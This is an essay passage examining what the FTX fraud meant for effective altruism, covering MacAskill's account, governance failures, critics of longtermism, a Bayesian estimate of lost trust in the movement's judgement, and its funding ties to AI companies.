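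But unlike most of those investors, some effective altruists had worked alongside the people who left Alameda over Bankman-Fried's conduct. Those effective altruists didn't need proof of a crime to decide against making him the movement's public face. MacAskill admitted part of this in his statement, writing that Bankman-Fried and FTX had enjoyed a lot of goodwill, some of it from their association with ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he added in a passage that Daily Nous quotes.

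For more than a year after the collapse, MacAskill said little about what he had known. When journalists sent him questions in 2023, he declined to answer while a law firm was carrying out an investigation for Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that the lawyers had found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew of the fraud, but it did not publish their report. Some effective altruists wanted a wider inquiry. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that the movement had to work out what had contributed to the crime and how to avoid contributing to another, for the sake of integrity and accountability rather than public relations. An inquiry into who knew about the theft would not answer those questions, because a group can unknowingly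 help a fraudster by praising him, lending him its good name and not asking him awkward questions.

MacAskill gave a long account in an interview on 16 April 2024, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (Greenberg, 2024). Greenberg asked him what should have counted as red flags, whether Bankman-Fried had ever believed in the movement's principles, and whether he had applied utilitarianism naively. A naive utilitarian acts on a quick calculation without allowing for mistakes in it or for the value of being trustworthy. MacAskill doubted that a careful calculation lay behind the fraud. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who interviewed dozens of executives convicted of white-collar crimes for *Why They Do It* (2016), similarly found that few of them had stopped to weigh the costs and benefits of what they were doing.

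This explanation suits MacAskill because it clears the ideas he taught of blame, but the state of FTX's books supports it. A company whose records were too poor to show what it owed could not have worked out the expected value of spending its customers' deposits. The falsified records show that Bankman-Fried knew he was deceiving people, but someone can lie deliberately without reasoning from a theory of ethics.

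If MacAskill is right about this, Matthews' complaint becomes stronger. Overconfidence and missing controls are ordinary causes of fraud and have ordinary remedies: independent directors, proper audits, and someone who can say no to the founder. A movement that prides itself on finding neglected, cheap ways to prevent harm had overlooked these remedies in the company that was paying many of its bills.

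### Longtermism and AI safety after the fraud

The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* says that FTX's failure led to the "discrediting" of both movements. That was a fair description of their reputation at the time, but it has held up less well since. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with effective altruism's principles support it. The figure may overstate its support, since Singer helped to start the movement and people who know its principles are more likely than most to agree with them. But it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Bankman-Fried put an end to effective altruism.

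A fall in reputation would not show that the ideas were wrong. John Quiggin, the economist who defended aid against Leif Wenar, has pointed out that a claim does not become false because a bad person advocates it. For example, trials have shown that bed nets protect the children who sleep under them, and they do so no matter who paid for them. Mounk criticises the movement in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, but he still finds it galling that rich donors buy new gyms for universities that already have good ones, when the same money could do far more elsewhere.

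Alice Crary objects to longtermism on grounds that have little to do with Bankman-Fried's character. In a 2023 essay she called it a toxic ideology because, in her view, it draws attention away from people who are suffering now and leaves unchallenged the economic system she holds responsible for much of their suffering. She would not be satisfied with Quiggin's reply. A philosophy concerned with how the rich give, and seldom with how they became rich, will tend to attract donors who prefer not to discuss where their money came from. This is a serious criticism of how the movement chooses its allies, but it does not address longtermism's premises about future people. Someone could accept those premises and still agree with Crary about capitalism.

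Quiggin's point is a weaker defence of AI safety than of bed nets, because AI safety has no trials to read and outsiders have to take much more on trust. A donor who believes that $1 million spent on AI safety does more good than saving 240 lives from malaria is relying on somebody's judgement, often that of people who also vouched for Bankman-Fried. Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* records a related complaint, that the movement puts numbers on highly speculative outcomes and mistakes their precision for truth.

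Bayes' theorem, the subject of Chivers' 2024 book, gives a rough idea of how much trust the episode should cost. Suppose, before the collapse, you thought it equally likely that the movement's leaders were good or poor judges of such things. Poor judges, let us say, would miss a fraud like this one 95% of the time, and good judges would miss it 80% of the time, since it also fooled experienced investors. Learning that the leaders missed it multiplies the odds that they are poor judges by

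0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19,

which raises the probability from 50% to about 54%. If you think the complaints of 2018 should have alerted them, and that good judges would have missed the fraud only half the time, the probability rises to about 66%. The figures are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Someone who thinks the warnings were vague should hardly change their mind about the leaders, and someone who thinks the warnings were clear should now be noticeably slower to accept their estimates, of AI risk or anything else. In neither case does the fraud tell us anything about how AI systems behave.

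The question of trust has since returned. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports an uproar over the hiring of Ellison to the administrative staff of Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects. Torres expects Anthropic's stock-market flotation to bring the movement many billions of dollars. Anthropic is a real business and nobody has accused it of anything like FTX's fraud, but a movement that gets much of its money from one company will again find it awkward to criticise its donors. Williams (2026) makes that objection in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, though unlike most of the movement's critics he takes the danger from AI seriously. He considers effective altruists too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

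Worry about AI spread long ago beyond the people who first wrote about it. Forlini reported that critics of the Trump administration's attack on effective altruism called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. For several years, Pew Research Center surveys have found far more Americans concerned than excited about the spread of AI. Few of these people can have got their worries from Bankman-Fried's grantees. But wide concern does not make the argument about extinction sound, since large majorities have feared things that never happened. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, still separates AI safety, which he treats as a practical matter, from AI doom, which he does not believe in.
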